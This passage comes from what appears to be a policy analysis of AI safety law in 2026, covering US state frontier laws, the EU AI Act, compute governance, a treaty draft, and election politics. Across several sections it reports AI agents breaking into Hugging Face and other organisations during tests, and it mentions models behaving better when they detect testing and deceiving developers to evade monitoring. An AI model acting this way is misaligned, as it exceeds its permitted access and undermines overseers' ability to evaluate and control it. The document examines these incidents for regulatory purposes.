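Auditing also poses practical difficulties. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. Few people understand frontier models well enough to audit their developers, and many of those who do have worked for one. The state may get only the redacted report. A developer could also start and finish a dangerous training run between annual audits.

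### Liability for harm

If a developer expects to be held liable for the harm its model causes, it has a financial reason to spend more on preventing that harm, even if nobody in government knows which precautions are best. Insurers may also require good safety practices before they cover the developer.

None of the three states has created a new right for victims to sue. Only the attorney general can seek the main penalties, and New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts. All three leave existing legal remedies in place, so an injured person could still sue for negligence. The published frameworks might help a lawyer show that the developer knew about a danger and had promised to guard against it.

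Liability is weakest against the largest harms. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of damage. Society's expected loss is $20 billion, but a developer worth $500 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is $5 billion. The company would be irrational to spend $10 billion on removing the risk, although everyone else would be better off if it did. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, liability adds nothing to the developer's existing incentive to protect itself, because nobody would be left to sue. Victims of smaller harms would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, and New York's act preserves the developer's right to argue that somebody else was responsible.

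### Testing or licensing before release

Medicines and aircraft need official approval before companies can sell them. A similar law for AI would make a developer submit evidence that a model is safe, and let a regulator refuse approval if the evidence was poor. Unlike a disclosure requirement, such a law would put the burden of proof on the developer.

California came closer to this in 2024 with SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models* says the bill would have required developers to test a model extensively before launch and have a way to shut it down. SB 53 requires neither. In the EU, providers must evaluate the most powerful models themselves, but they don't need a licence to release them.

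In Asterisk, Nat Purser proposes a public safety institute with more power than the federal government's existing centre for AI standards. She adds that it must study how people use a model as well as the model itself, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue. A system that is harmless in a chat window may do harm if it has access to a company's bank account. A regulator would therefore need far more staff and expertise than it would to run a fixed set of tests.

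Even a well-funded regulator can refuse a licence only for dangers that tests reveal. A model may do something in ordinary use that nobody thought to test, or behave better when it can tell that it is being tested. Testing can also cause harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in a cybersecurity evaluation, the kind of work that a testing law would increase. Any such law should therefore set rules for isolating models during tests, rather than regulating them only at release.

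### Which laws could stop a training run

Officials in California, New York and Illinois could use these laws to learn about a dangerous training run or to punish the company afterwards, but not to order the company to stop. In New York and Illinois, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, but the statement gives only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact details. A developer that files it and pays its share of the regulator's costs may train any model it likes. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any costs the developer owes.

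A developer could promise more than the law requires. If its framework said it would stop training at a certain level of danger, continuing past that level would break the law in all three states once their framework rules are in force. The attorney general could then seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. The company might prefer to pay the penalty, or to rewrite the promise before reaching that level.

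The EU has the strongest power of the four. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It can also request measures to reduce a risk if its own evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. Losing the European market would be expensive, so the threat may persuade a company to change how it trains its models. But after withdrawing a model from sale, the developer can still train it and use it elsewhere.

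To stop a training run before it produces a dangerous model, a government would need to require a licence for training itself, control the necessary chips, or have a treaty that banned the run. Disclosure and audits can at best reveal the danger to someone with the power to act, while liability makes producing a dangerous model more expensive. Supporters of the existing laws can reasonably say that people won't vote to stop a danger they have never heard about. Advocates who expect dangerous AI within a year or two may find this approach too slow.

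### The Hugging Face break-in under each law

The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents shows how these laws would work. Only the Californian and European rules applied at the time, so this section describes the others as if they had been fully in force.

| Law | Before the break-in | During it | After OpenAI discovered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Follow a published framework; send the state summaries of internal risks | Warn an authority within 24 hours of finding an imminent risk to life | Report within 15 days, if it was a critical safety incident |
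| New York RAISE Act | The same, and file a disclosure statement | The same | Report within 72 hours, on the same condition |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same as New York, and hire an annual auditor | The same | Report within 72 hours, on the same condition |
| EU AI Act | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and keep the model secure | Keep track of the incident | Report without undue delay, if it was a serious incident |

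Before the break-in, every state's framework rules would have required OpenAI to describe how it managed the risk of a model getting around its controls. None would have required OpenAI to isolate agents in a particular way during an evaluation, or to get permission to run the evaluation. An Illinois auditor might have noticed if staff were ignoring a written rule about isolation, but would have had little to check if the framework had no such rule.

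European law is broader here. The duty quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. But OpenAI could have disputed whether that duty applied to a model it had not yet offered in Europe.

No state law would have required OpenAI to switch the agents off during the attack. The 24-hour warning applies only if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, which a break-in at a software company normally doesn't.

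OpenAI might not have had to report the break-in afterwards either, because the three states define a "critical safety incident" very narrowly. There are four kinds:

1. Somebody gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
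4. A model deceives its developer in order to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The first and third require someone to have been physically injured. The second seems to require a disaster on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, although the wording is open to argument. That leaves the fourth, which requires deception of the developer. Breaking into another company is not in itself deception of the developer, so the answer would depend on whether the agents had hidden what they were doing from OpenAI. The definition also excludes behaviour in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". That exception might not have covered a test of hacking ability, which is not obviously a test of deception, but OpenAI's lawyers would certainly have raised it.

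In this case the definition of an incident would matter more than the reporting deadline, although much of the debate has been about whether that should be 15 days or 72 hours. Legislators could close the gap by adding a fifth kind of incident, in which a model gains unauthorised access to somebody else's computers, regardless of the damage. New York may not need a new law for this, because its act lets the responsible office consider additional reporting requirements by regulation.

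Even if an incident had been reportable, the report would have gone to officials in confidence. The public probably learned more from METR's published account in August than it would have from any of these laws. If OpenAI had broken its own framework, California's attorney general could have sought up to $1 million for each violation. The European Commission could have pressed for changes to a model on sale in Europe, but its power to fine began only in August.

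### Compute governance and export controls

Compute governance would let a government act before a company has a dangerous model to report. The government would record who buys large numbers of advanced chips and where they install them. Anyone planning a very large training run would have to declare it or ask permission, and officials could order the data centre to cut off a developer that broke the rules.

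The physical scale of training makes this plausible. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a developer might achieve 40% of that during training. At that rate, about 29,000 H100s would take 100 days to perform the 10<sup>26</sup> operations at which the state laws begin to apply. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw around 40 megawatts. A company using newer chips would need fewer of them and less power, but it still couldn't hide such a run in an office.

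Purser compares the problem with preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, which she thinks has gone fairly well because a weapons programme depends on rare materials. A data centre needs land, electricity, cooling, fibre-optic cable and chips. Only the most advanced chips are hard to get, so governments try to control those.

Export controls are the main example so far. The United States restricts sales of its best chips to China and some other countries. The immediate aim is to keep rivals behind, but safety advocates think a country that is well ahead can also slow down for safety tests without losing its lead, or can trade access to chips for cooperation, as Purser suggests.

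She also notes that export controls help in the short run but over time encourage the excluded country to use chips more efficiently and build its own supply chain, as China has been doing. The United States can therefore get the most in return for its chips while other countries still need them. Smuggling and the rental of chips in third countries shorten that period further.

Rules based on computing power also become outdated as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, as in the earlier illustrations, a developer could match today's 10<sup>26</sup>-operation model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about two years, and would no longer fall under the American laws. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions, but the legislature would still have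 to act on its advice.

### An international agreement and its compute limits

No single government can stop a training run in another country. The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limits training everywhere its members have authority. It sets much lower limits than any current law:

| Size of training run | Treatment under MIRI's draft |
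|---|---|
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Banned |
| From 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Allowed with monitoring |
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> operations | Allowed |

This treaty would ban training altogether at a hundredth of the scale at which the American state laws start requiring paperwork. The draft would also limit additional training of existing models to 10<sup>23</sup> operations, so that developers can't get round the ban by continually improving existing ones.

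Governments that distrust each other would need to check compliance. Under the draft, any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility where inspectors could monitor it. The process would run roughly as follows:

1. Each country declares its AI chips and moves them into registered data centres.
2. Inspectors count the chips and compare the total with sales and factory records, to find out whether any are missing.
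3. They monitor what the chips are doing, so that a data centre can run existing models for customers but can't secretly train a forbidden one.
4. Intelligence agencies look for undeclared sites, using satellite images and unusual electricity use.
5. If a country cheats, the others respond before it can finish a dangerous system.

The limits on chips help enforce the limits on training. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would need about 18 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations but five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Someone with a small undeclared group of chips could therefore do some unmonitored research, but couldn't carry out a forbidden training run in any useful time.

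Better algorithms would slowly undermine this as well. If efficiency tripled every year, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations a little over four years from now would match a run of 10<sup>26</sup> today. MIRI's draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. That ban is probably the hardest part to enforce, because inspectors can count the chips in a building more easily than they can find out what a dozen researchers are discussing. It would also restrict scientific work that is now legal, which some people who fear advanced AI would find hard to accept.

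The plan could fail even earlier, because the United States and China would first have to agree, along with enough other countries that developers had nowhere attractive to move. The draft acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. If it did, the agreement would be the only measure discussed here that could stop a dangerous training run in any major country and let other countries confirm that it had stopped.

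### Why some advocates want large, known data centres

All these forms of inspection are easier if AI companies use a few enormous sites. Masley calls it "very lucky" for AI governance that frontier models need a small number of gigantic campuses that give off a lot of heat. Inspectors can find these sites because they are so large, though protesters usually regard a data centre's size as part of the problem.

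Masley fears that opposition to construction could push companies to scatter their computers among smaller buildings, or even put them in space. New York's pause shows how this could happen, because the 40-megawatt site in the calculation above would fall below the pause's 50-megawatt threshold. If a company divided the same chips among 20 buildings, each building would draw 2 megawatts for them, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary business use. Training one model across distant sites is harder because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but a shortage of large sites would give companies a reason to solve that problem.

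Pushing data centres abroad could be worse, because American officials would then need another government's help to inspect them. But Masley isn't certain that concentrating them in one country is good, since that could give the country, or a few people in it, too much power.

One reply is that nobody is inspecting these campuses now. None of the four laws gives officials a right to enter a data centre, count its chips or find out what the chips are training. Disclosure statements in New York and Illinois must list the addresses of a company's offices but not of its data centres. Satellite images can show that a building is large and hot, but not whether its computers are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Until a government has the power to inspect it, a large campus helps its owner build frontier AI now, and the inspection meant to offset that may never happen.

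The argument for keeping AI chips at known sites has merit, but it is often taken too far. Inspectors need the chips to be concentrated and registered, but they don't need more of them. A freeze on all new construction would leave existing campuses in place and make their chips easier to count, because the total would grow more slowly. The danger of scattering comes mainly from piecemeal opposition, which closes one large site at a time and leaves developers free to build smaller ones or move abroad.

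Advocates could also ask for inspection rights directly. A state could require every large data centre, as a condition of its permit, to register how many AI chips it has and whether anyone uses them to train frontier models. Towns and counties would find this harder, because California's SB 53 overrides new local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models for the state. Residents who want to know what a data centre is training will therefore have to ask the state legislature to act. At least in those two states, the same provisions would probably also block the LessWrong proposal to add a ban on untested models to local moratoria.

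## Whether AI regulation can be passed and enforced

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI since 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce its own rules in August 2026. As of early December, no authority appears to have fined a developer under any of them. Governments have had more success in making developers publish plans and answer questions than in making them change what they build. The main exception, an American order in June that took two of Anthropic's models offline, relied on export controls rather than an AI safety law.

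### The bill that California's governor vetoed

The campaign for regulation began with the defeat of SB 1047, a bill by the state senator Scott Wiener that California's legislature passed in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test such a model before launch, be able to shut it down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. For violations that caused serious harm, the maximum penalty would have been 10% of the cost of the training compute the first time and 30% after that.

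Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill. In his veto message, Newsom argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered, and that regulating only large models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same training threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. This suggests he objected more to the duties in SB 1047 than to its focus on large models.

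### What legislators took out

Wiener also wrote SB 53, which required much less. New York legislators passed a fairly strong RAISE Act in June 2025 and then agreed to weaken it.

| Provision | First proposed in | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before launch and a way to shut a model down | SB 1047 | Left out of SB 53 |
| Annual outside audits | SB 1047, from 2026 | Left out of SB 53; adopted by Illinois, from 2028 |
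| A ban on releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | RAISE Act, 2025 version | Removed |
| Fines of up to $10 million, then $30 million | RAISE Act, earlier version | Cut to $1 million, then $3 million |

New York's legislators weakened the state's AI act even though voters supported it. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (2026) reports that 84% of New Yorkers supported the bill in a poll and that it passed both chambers easily. According to the article, the sponsors reduced the fines to bring them closer to California's. The bill also needed the signature of Governor Hochul, who signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature.

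In both states, the legislature was willing to go further than the governor. An advocate with limited time might do better to lobby the governor's office than to commission another poll. Governors can also pause data centres, as Hochul did, so the campaigns for regulation and against data centres will often be asking the same person for different things.

### Attempts to stop states from legislating

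In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. They put the ban in a budget bill, which can pass the Senate with a simple majority but may contain only measures that affect the budget. To get round that rule, a Senate committee rewrote the ban in June as a condition for broadband grants.

Politicians who agree on little else opposed the proposal. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* lists among the opponents the Republican Marjorie Taylor Greene, who said she would not vote for "the development of Skynet", the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, and 260 state legislators, half of them Republicans. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters of pre-emption tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill and failed. These are the regulatory side's clearest victories so far, although they only preserved the states' freedom to act.

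President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws through Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. The order also barred states with "onerous" laws from some broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. In 2026 Illinois passed its frontier law, and the governor of Connecticut signed a broad AI law that the technology industry had asked him to veto.

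The order may have had more effect in Colorado. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI law. Before any court ruled, the legislature replaced the law with one based mainly on notices, and EPIC complained that this removed important safety and testing requirements. Lawsuits can therefore help weaken a law even without a court ruling. But Governor Jared Polis had doubted the original law since signing it, so he may have needed little persuasion to change it.

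The order also did not stop the Federal Trade Commission from proposing a policy statement in July 2026 under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC says the agency has no such power. Until a court decides, the threat of a lawsuit may lead cautious legislators to copy California's law and go no further.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what the White House called an accord on superintelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers the companies' internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and nobody can sue a company for ignoring it, though Trump described it as "morally binding".

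The accord's terms are similar to Illinois's audit requirement and apply sooner. But if a company hired a friendly auditor or cancelled the audit, the Illinois attorney general could sue it from 2028, whereas under the accord the White House could only object.

The accord could help or hinder later legislation. Companies may tell Congress that it has made legislation unnecessary. But a company that has promised to hire an auditor will find it hard to argue that it can't comply with a law requiring one. Advocates could ask each of the six to support a law containing the same promises, and publish the answers.

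### Federal bills after the midterms

The federal bill closest to becoming law began as a draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published in June. As an offer to the industry, it would have overridden some state AI laws for three years. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill in July as the FRONTIER Act. It covered only developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and it would have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting.

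Those areas include most of what the three state laws do. A three-year freeze on them might also have stopped New York from using its existing law to require reports of more kinds of incident. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah with his own AI safety bill, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). If compute and algorithmic efficiency each tripled every year, as in the earlier illustrations, effective compute would grow 729-fold before the states could act again.

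The Democrats' victory in November led to a new version of the bill. Trahan published an outline on 19 November, under which federal law would set a minimum standard and states could keep or pass stricter laws. Lau and colleagues add that the new version would expand incident reporting. It would also require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI systems to help build new ones with little human involvement, because a review before release would miss this use.

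Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go on without him, which could lose her the Republican votes she needs. Democrats are four short of the 60 votes the bill would need in the Senate, and Trump could veto it. In March his administration asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". A federal minimum that lets states keep stricter laws is nearly the opposite. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects bipartisan interest to create openings, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government.

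A federal bill that protects state AI laws would be worth having but may never reach the president. Advocates may therefore have to decide in 2027 whether to accept a bill that limits the states, which could attract enough Republicans to pass but might leave the public with less protection than Illinois will soon provide. They can reasonably refuse a weak federal deal because state laws already exist and more are likely. They would have less reason to refuse if the courts started striking those state laws down.

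The technology industry has a reason beyond self-interest for wanting a single standard. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told the panel Fiefia spoke on that conflicting rules are especially expensive for small firms. His group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, and states enacted 131 of them. Few of those concern frontier models, though, and the FRONTIER Act's threshold would exclude almost every small firm. Fiefia thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and would leave matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states.

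Some members of Congress have at least organised to work on AI. In November, a bipartisan group launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen House members and plans to help Congress respond when AI systems malfunction. Congress is less likely to create a powerful select committee, because some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions.

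The FRONTIER Act is more likely than the Sanders moratorium to become law in some form, because it has had a Republican author from the start and contains nothing that either party's leaders have ruled out. But it would do far less to slow AI developers down.

### Export controls on chips

Congress may act sooner on chips than on AI models. Lau and colleagues report that the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both want the annual defence bill to restrict chip exports. One proposal would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. Compute governance therefore has more support than any bill on frontier models so far, although most of its supporters are concerned about China rather than loss of control.

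Enforcement of existing chip export controls has been poor. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had yet shipped, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of helping get restricted chips to China, before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce did not add the company to its list of restricted firms until 23 November 2026, after the case became a national scandal.

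Chip controls depend on officials being willing to enforce them, even though they are supposed to be easier to enforce than other regulation because inspectors can count chips. A president can approve exports that an earlier policy would have blocked. Until recently, developers could also avoid the controls by renting chips in other countries, and the Commerce Department did not issue a rule on this until 16 November.

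### What the European Commission has done

The Commission has moved fairly quickly by the standards of a regulator:

- 2 August 2026: The Commission gained powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, explains.
- Late August: It sent its first formal requests for information. Some concerned safety, security and outside evaluations. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.
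- 11 September: After the summer's incidents with AI agents, a spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, says it had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents.
- October: It asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the episodes in which their models had broken into other organisations during tests.
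- 24 November: It received the two companies' replies, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026).
- Early December: Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that it planned to open formal proceedings against both that month or in January.

So far the Commission has asked the two companies questions, but it has not fined either of them or restricted a model. Almost half a year will have passed between the break-in at Hugging Face and the start of formal proceedings. But the Commission can fine a company for misleading answers, and it can evaluate the model itself if the answers are inadequate. It has also asked how the two companies have changed their risk assessments since the summer, which no American state has publicly asked them.

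The proceedings could settle whether the act covers these incidents, which is more important than a fine. Lawyers disagree about this, as Constantin reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), because the act has exemptions for research and the agents were taking part in tests inside the companies. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission wins that argument, it will have authority over what developers do before release, when many safety advocates expect the worst accidents. If it loses, the strongest of the current laws will apply mainly to finished products.

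Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that companies' warnings about AI destroying humanity might be partly marketing. She added that a company that calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. That is a sensible test for a regulator, and she can apply it without believing in superintelligence. Trump may make it harder to apply, because he often accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

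The EU has also shown that it can ban a type of AI system outright. Since 2 December, it has prohibited the sale and use of systems that make intimate images of people without their consent, and companies that break the ban can be fined up to 7% of their worldwide turnover (*EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, The Brussels Times, 2026). The maximum fine for frontier developers is 3%. Legislators find it easier to ban a harm that has already happened to thousands of people than one that experts expect, but a group such as ControlAI could still ask for a ban on superintelligence in the same legal form.

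### Enforcement in the states

California is the only state whose frontier law is already in force, and its attorney general does not appear to have sued anyone under it. The nearest thing to a case is a February 2026 accusation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI released a coding model without safeguards that its own safety framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI disputed that reading of the framework.

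Nobody could have made this accusation before SB 53, when a company could ignore its framework without breaking the law. Because the company writes the standard it has to meet, the argument was about what OpenAI's framework meant rather than whether the model was safe.

Eleven months without a lawsuit doesn't prove that California's SB 53 has failed, since prosecutors may be investigating privately and incident reports are confidential. Probably nobody outside the state's government knows whether the law has changed any company's behaviour. The state's first public summary of incidents, due from January 2027, should give some idea of how much developers have reported.

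### The order that took Fable and Mythos offline

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of its most advanced model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. A US official confirmed the order. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

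The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way round the safeguards that stop people using Fable for hacking. The company had seen the technique used to find a few minor, known software flaws, and said other public models could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and outsiders can't easily judge whether the order was reasonable without the government's evidence.

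The export controls lasted less than three weeks. On 27 June the government let some American organisations that run critical infrastructure use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* adds that the company introduced new filters for dangerous requests and promised to let the government evaluate its models before release. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*.

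In 18 days, the government obtained a promise that officials would get access to a model before release, which no state law requires of developers. Governments can act very quickly when officials see a threat to national security and already have a suitable power, which undermines the claim that they are too slow to control AI companies.

But export controls are a crude tool for AI safety. The order restricted who could use the models, so Anthropic could presumably have kept training a successor while they were offline. It also depended on a few officials who didn't have to explain their decisions. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. There is no evidence that the dispute led to the June order, but a law with published tests and a right of appeal would give people less reason to suspect that it did.

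Officials also used the power inconsistently. The government asked for a limited release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June, but it does not appear to have issued a similar order when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the following month. Advocates could reasonably ask Congress to replace this improvised power with a statutory one that covers dangerous training as well as foreign users.

### What elections have shown

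The most direct test of AI safety with voters was Alex Bores's run for Congress in New York's 12th district. Bores, the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, campaigned for mandatory incident reports, independent testing of frontier models and a possible emergency shutdown for AI. On 23 June he lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, with about 35% of the vote to Lasher's 39%.

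Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* reports that Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI investors and OpenAI's president, spent more than $8 million against Bores, while funds that support AI safety spent over $19 million for him. His defeat is weak evidence that voters rejected AI safety, because Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman and the governor, and at least $10 million from Michael Bloomberg. Bores' chance of winning on a prediction market rose from 10% when the industry's fund entered the race in November 2025 to 31% the day before the vote. The attacks may have helped him by making him famous.

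The industry's fund spent $8 million to defeat the author of a disclosure law, and the district's Democrats chose Lasher. The result was less of a setback than it looked for advocates who want both regulation and a halt to data centre construction, because Lasher also supports a national moratorium on building them. In his victory speech, he said he would not take his cues from either side's AI companies.

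The two strategies conflicted more directly in North Carolina in March, when Sanders endorsed Nida Allam and an AI safety fund backed Valerie Foushee. The fund belonged to the network of Public First Action, which Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, founded with a former Republican congressman. Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million this year, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* A group that needs votes in Congress for technical laws has good reason to support incumbents in both parties, but Sanders wants to replace many of those incumbents with people further to the left. The two sides may therefore pay for opposing advertisements even if they agree about the danger of AI.

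Such conflicts aren't inevitable. William Lawrence won a House seat in Michigan after building his campaign around opposition to local data centres, and he has also called for a pause in AI development. Wiener's campaign for Nancy Pelosi's old House seat in San Francisco is weak evidence about the appeal of AI safety, because voters there already knew him for his work on housing.

November's election results pleased both supporters of AI regulation and opponents of data centres. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and on the same day voters approved more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres. Because the poll asked about AI and data centres together, a new member of Congress can't tell from it whether people were voting for safer models or against data centres.

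The backlash may still have helped the campaign for regulation by making politicians less afraid of the industry's money. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the rival AI funds spent heavily in the primaries but largely stopped once it was clear how voters felt about data centres and AI. If the funds stopped because of voters' views, protesters who never mentioned frontier models made it safer for politicians to regulate those models.

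### Whether weak laws get stronger

Critics of the regulatory approach think companies accept a law only after legislators have removed everything that would constrain them. The record in California and New York supports this view, since the duties that would have let a court or regulator object to the model itself were dropped, leaving mostly documentation requirements. Advocates who work only on laws that can pass may spend years securing more requirements of this kind.

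The other complaint is that regulation takes too long. SB 1047 would have required annual audits from 2026. Because it was vetoed, the first audits are due in Illinois in 2028, four years after California's legislature voted for them. Fiefia withdrew his Utah bill in 2026 and must start again in the coming session. If dangerous AI arrives before 2028, these audits will come too late to help.

It is not clear that protests get results faster than regulation. Governor Hochul's pause took effect far sooner than any audit will, but if the backlash of 2026 reduces operating capacity, the reduction should also appear only around 2028.

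Supporters of early laws reply that a weak duty can be tightened later. Bores's team called the RAISE Act a "first step". Some evidence supports this view. New York set a reporting deadline of 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, and Illinois restored the audits that SB 53 had left out, less than a year after Newsom signed it. When AI agents started breaking into other companies' systems, Trahan could add stronger reporting rules to a bill she already had in Congress, which would take much less time than starting from nothing.

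Legislators can loosen laws just as easily. Colorado's did so before a court had ruled. The outcome seems to depend on whether something alarming happens while a bill can still be amended, and whether somebody has the wording ready. New York will be an early test from January 2027, when its regulators could start requiring reports of break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, unless Congress has taken away their power to do so.

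## How AI companies and their employees respond to each kind of pressure

Companies that fear a campaign usually spend money to defeat it or make concessions. By that measure, AI companies and their investors take regulation more seriously than data centre protests. The industry's best-known political fund targeted the legislator who wrote a state safety law, whereas developers have mostly responded to residents by offering to cover costs or going elsewhere. But spending is an unreliable measure of fear. The industry is also divided about regulation. Some company heads now ask for it, but none appears to support limits on data centre construction.

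### Paying for what residents complain about

At the White House in March, four large technology companies made the broadest promise so far, a non-binding pledge on energy costs. It addresses complaints about electricity bills at a price the companies can probably afford, but it doesn't cover noise or secrecy.

Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026) reports that a group including the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone was seeking about $35 billion to give Anthropic more than 1 GW of computing capacity. If a project of that size came with $100 million for a town's schools and water pipes, the gift would add about 0.3% to the cost. A company short of capacity would be foolish to spend a year arguing over that amount. OpenAI wrote in an April 2026 memo that "compute is now a product constraint" (quoted in Tangermann, *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging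 About Is Actually Kind of Sad*).

AI companies also leave much of the fight over data centres to others. Developers, not the companies that would have used the computers, fought in court over Saline Township and the Digital Gateway.

Investors were fairly relaxed about local opposition to data centres before the midterms. Axios' *Data center investors are overlooking the political risks* reports that many saw it as a public education problem that would fade after the election. They thought that even if it didn't, plenty of states would still accept new projects. One Wall Street executive said investors were financing decades of expected demand, while politics was focused on the next election.

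That confidence looks misplaced now that AI-related shares have fallen since the election and the new governors have promised pauses. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* reports that New York state senator Kristen Gonzalez has been trying to extend Hochul's one-year pause and has campaigned for this in conservative parts of the state.

### Whether low spending means little worry

Masley thinks the big AI companies spend little of their revenue countering the backlash, and he takes this as a sign that it doesn't worry them much. He gives no figures, and even if he is right about the spending, the conclusion doesn't follow.

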